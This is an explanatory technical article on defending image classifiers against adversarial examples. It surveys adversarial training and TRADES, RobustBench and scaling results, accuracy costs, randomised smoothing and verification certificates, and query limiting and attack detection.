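Adversarial training has held up best among defences against white-box attacks. The best such classifier on CIFAR-10 labels 73.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while an ordinary classifier labels none correctly. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Other defences come with a proof that no attack within a certain budget can succeed, but that budget is small for large images. Services can also limit or monitor queries, which hinders attackers who need many queries but not those who prepare the adversarial image beforehand.

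### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where θ stands for the weights of the network f. The inner problem is the attacker's Max Loss problem. For each batch of training images, a few steps of PGD find an approximate solution. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats this with the next batch.

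In the four-pixel example, an attacker with any budget above 0.0375 can change the label from cat to dog. If training halves the differences between the two classes' weights, the label stays cat for budgets up to 0.075. But the classifier also becomes half as sensitive to real differences between cats and dogs, which helps explain why robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy.

TRADES, a variant from 2019, separates the two aims. For each image it minimises

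L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list is from another. The first term rewards the right answer on the original image. The second penalises any change in the answer under noise, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β gives more weight to stability.

RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy that any known test has found. The table gives some of RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

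| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| With a larger network and extra data | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| With 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

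The second and third rows use the same network design, so TRADES gained nine points of robust accuracy and lost about two points of clean accuracy. Most of the later progress came with more data and larger networks.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally accepts only classifiers that have useful gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop, in order to exclude defences that merely mask gradients. Some scores are still inflated under the first test, AutoAttack. Adding a component called MeanSparse to the top classifier in the table seemed to raise its robust accuracy on that test from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack that used a substitute for the component's gradient lowered the figure to 73.1%, slightly below the original classifier's.

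### What does scale buy?

The top classifier comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who studied how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack to formulas such as

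loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The fit showed that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Another network, trained entirely on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

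The fit also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. The top classifier took a little over 10²¹ operations. These estimates extend the curve to about a billion times more computation than anyone has tried, so the exact figures are very uncertain. They also assume current methods, and a better training algorithm could change the curve.

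Larger gains have come on ImageNet, where RobustBench uses a budget of 4/255. The best classifier in Croce and colleagues' table has 59.7% robust accuracy and 78.6% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under the same attack and budget for AdvXL, a method that isn't in the table. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned web images, roughly a thousand times the number in the standard ImageNet training set.

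### The computing bill

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step using the usual ten-step PGD attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole. Once trained, the classifier takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

AdvXL reduces computation by doing most of the training on small images with a weak attack. The network first learns from images of 112 by 112 pixels with one PGD step each, then trains briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels with three steps. In a test on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut computation by 75%, but accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0% on clean images and from 54.5% to 52.5% under PGD. Without the second stage, accuracy under PGD was only 39.3%.

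Developers with modest resources can also use the one-step training from *Fast is better than free*. It gives 43.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to Mądry and colleagues' 44.0% but about 30 percentage points below the best classifier.

### Are all the remaining errors really errors?

An attack can alter an image so much that people no longer see the original class. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. To check for this problem, three team members and GPT-4 labelled each of those altered images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

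By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, and some of the images clearly showed the wrong class. In the rest, people could no longer tell what the object was. If people correctly labelled all the images the classifier got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling for classifiers.

This is stronger evidence than Fort's two pictures that some successful attacks shouldn't count, but invalid images account for only 28% of the classifier's errors under attack. Leaving them out raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and average human accuracy to 96.5%.

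The count of invalid images may also be too high, because CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and people sometimes mislabel even the unaltered versions. People correctly labelled about 64% of these 2,629 images after the attack, which the researchers report was 25% lower than for the originals. If they mean percentage points, people also mislabelled about 300 of the originals on average, so some images may have been hard to recognise from the start.

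The result probably also depends on the classifier, because an attack on an ordinary network needs much smaller changes, which rarely alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training also produce invalid images. Adversarial training would then teach the network to give those images labels that no longer fit.

### How much ordinary accuracy is lost?

Papers on defences usually report the clean accuracy of the defended classifier without showing what an ordinary one would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench. The last two columns show their average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first against the best ordinary classifier on record and then against one of the same or a similar design.

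| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Behind the best | Behind a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs and much more training data. On ImageNet, a gap of 8.5 points means that the error rate on unaltered photographs rises from about 18% to 27%. On CIFAR-10 it rises from about 5% to 12.5%, so the average defended classifier makes roughly two and a half times as many mistakes.

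For about half of the classifiers in the matched comparison, Bunzel could not find a published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used that of a related design instead. Using only exact matches reduces the gap on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 to 14.0 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact.

The averages also include many old classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust classifiers average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary one. On ImageNet, the ten most robust are still 13.1 points below the best.

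A developer can recover some clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, a combination called MixedNUTS has 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the most robust single network in Croce and colleagues' table. However, it requires running two networks for every image.

### What if the attacker uses a different kind of change?

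Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of noise used in training. ℓ∞ noise makes only small changes to each value, so a network trained only on it may not resist ℓ2 noise, which can change a few values by a large amount.

Training against one type of noise can give some protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against ℓ∞ noise, but it beat the previous best ℓ∞-trained classifiers by 14.2 points against ℓ2 noise and 12.9 points against ℓ1 noise (which limits the sum of the absolute changes). Singh, Croce and Hein improved resistance to ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise by changing the network's design. In vision transformers and similar networks, they replaced the initial step that cuts the image into patches with convolutional layers.

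Defences do worse when the attacker can choose among many kinds of attack. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 defended models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. A classifier that fails completely against one attack can still have a high average if it does well against most of the others. In Talluri's own tests of leading classifiers, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points lower than average robustness.

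Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling natural changes. In a test by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 74.4% of images correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Averaged over many kinds of image corruption, though, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

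Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas randomised smoothing gives a lower bound that no attack can break. It starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new one:

1. Make many copies of the image x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy with f.
3. Return the most common label.

Suppose f assigns label c to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ, and the share labelled c may fall. The guarantee comes from working out how far this share could fall for the worst possible f.

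Moving the centre makes some noisy images more common and others rarer. For Gaussian noise, how much more common an image becomes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, and increases with that distance. The worst f therefore gives the label c to the images that lie furthest in the opposite direction, since those become rarer. Its decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. By the formula that Ford and colleagues used for errors in noise, the plane is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attack, the share of copies labelled c is

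Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Every other f with the same p keeps at least this share, so the majority label cannot change within that distance, which is called the certified radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the method to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The argument doesn't use the gradient or assume any particular attack, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

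With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1, more than nine times that radius. If the noise changes every value equally, a radius of 0.64 covers less than half a brightness level per value, a change that saving the image would erase. The certificate is more useful against concentrated changes, since it covers a change of 163 levels to a single value. On a smaller CIFAR-10 image, the same radius covers evenly spread noise of almost three levels per value.

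### What smoothing costs

The developer can't test every possible noisy copy, so they have to estimate p from a sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the label c, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.890. Using this lower bound instead of 0.9 reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.61. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network.

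The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, this shows only that p is at least 0.9993 at the same confidence level, so the radius is at most 3.2σ. Reaching 6.1 would therefore require a σ of about 1.9, almost twice the full range from black to white, and few base classifiers could recognise anything through that much noise.

*LipNeXt* argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That seems too strict for most uses, because wrong certificates are much rarer than ordinary classification errors. The computation smoothing requires is a bigger obstacle, and computation is also why Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences often impractical.

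Randomized smoothing runs a base classifier on many randomly noised copies of an image, counts the labels, and allows for uncertainty in the count. The base classifier must therefore work well on noisy images. It can be trained on them, or a diffusion model can remove the noise before classification. Diffusion purification uses similar steps but lacks smoothing's robustness guarantee.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for earlier methods that use other kinds of noise to certify an ℓ1 radius. The best of them reached a certified accuracy of 69.8% at a radius of 0.5, 59.4% at 1.0 and 29.2% at 3.0. Without training on noisy images, none of the methods exceeded 12.8%, barely above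 the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

These radii are small. An ℓ1 radius of 3.0 allows a total change of 3, enough to take three values from black to white, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows about 96. The paper's method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. It certifies images nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher reported certified accuracy.

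### Proofs without sampling

Exact verification aims to prove that no noise within a budget changes a particular network's answer. If the noise can't switch any of the network's ReLUs on or off, the image stays within one linear region and the worst noise is easy to find. But if the noise can switch 50 ReLUs independently, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to consider. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially, which limits exact verification to fairly small networks.

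Faster methods calculate a range that each neuron's output must stay within. These ranges tend to be too wide because the methods ignore how the neurons' outputs depend on each other. For example, if v lies between −1 and 1, a method that treats the two v's in v − v as unrelated gives a range of −2 to 2, although the answer is always zero. These errors accumulate over many layers, so these methods may fail to certify a safe image.

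Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this tends to reduce accuracy. One such network on RobustBench has five layers, while the top classifier uses a nominally 94-layer design. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the smaller network provably classifies 32.2% of images correctly under any attack, and AutoAttack leaves it with 32.6%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between those figures, whereas an attack alone would give only the upper bound. But its clean accuracy is only 44.7%, which is lower than the top classifier's accuracy under attack.

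A third kind of proof uses a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. If the ℓ2 change in the logits is never larger than the ℓ2 change in the image, the gap between any two logits can change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation. An image whose top logit leads by m therefore keeps its predicted label within a radius of m/√2. Computing this radius takes one forward pass and has no sampling error.

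Keeping the limit tight in a deep network is difficult because the limits of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 1.5 could stretch them by a factor of 58. Designers therefore constrain every layer, which makes it harder for the network to fit the data. *LipNeXt* extends this approach to networks with more than a billion parameters, so network size restricts this method much less than it restricts exact verification.

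A proof also depends on the software that checks it. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of tests that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

### Limiting and watching queries

A company that keeps its model's weights private can make query-based attacks harder without changing the classifier, most simply by limiting the number of queries per user. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the label-only targeted attack that took a median of 2.7 million queries would need more than seven years. However, Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 after a median of 11 queries, so a limit low enough to stop it would also block many ordinary users. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts.

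Fenaux and colleagues consider rate limits the main defence against query-based attacks. This view is reasonable for targeted attacks that use only the model's output labels, but too optimistic for untargeted attacks on undefended models that return probabilities.

The service can give attackers less information by hiding or rounding the probabilities. In the four-pixel example, lowering the first pixel by 0.04 reduces the probability of cat from 0.415 to 0.404. A service that reports only one decimal place returns 0.4 both times, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped. Larger changes may still alter the rounded probability, and an attacker who sees only labels can use HopSkipJump or a similar attack. Hiding the probabilities raises the number of queries needed but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Legitimate users also lose information about how confident the classifier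 is.

A service can also randomise its scores by multiplying all the logits by one random positive number before each answer. This leaves the top label unchanged, so it doesn't affect attacks that use only labels, but it makes cat's measured lead over dog vary between queries. An attacker who sees every probability can cancel the random factor by using a ratio of leads, as the DLR loss does. In the example, cat's lead over dog divided by its lead over fox falls from 0.75 to 0.55 when the first pixel changes, whatever the random number is.

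A service can also look for query-based attacks, because they submit long series of nearly identical images. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, rounds the pixel values, computes short codes (hashes) from overlapping stretches of them, and keeps some of the codes as a fingerprint. If a new image shares many codes with an earlier one, Blacklight treats it as part of an attack. It compares images across all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

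In its developers' tests, Blacklight did very well against standard attacks. Later attacks evaded Blacklight and several similar detectors by adjusting the size of their steps and the spacing of their queries to avoid a match. As with defences based on masked gradients, the first tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. The detector may still force the attacker to use more queries. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, who may upload several frames of one video or repeated shots of the same scene.

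None of these measures stops a transfer attack, because the attacker submits a single finished image and doesn't need the target classifier's scores. There is no series of queries to limit or compare. Protection then depends on the classifier itself, and defended classifiers resist transferred noise far better than undefended ones.
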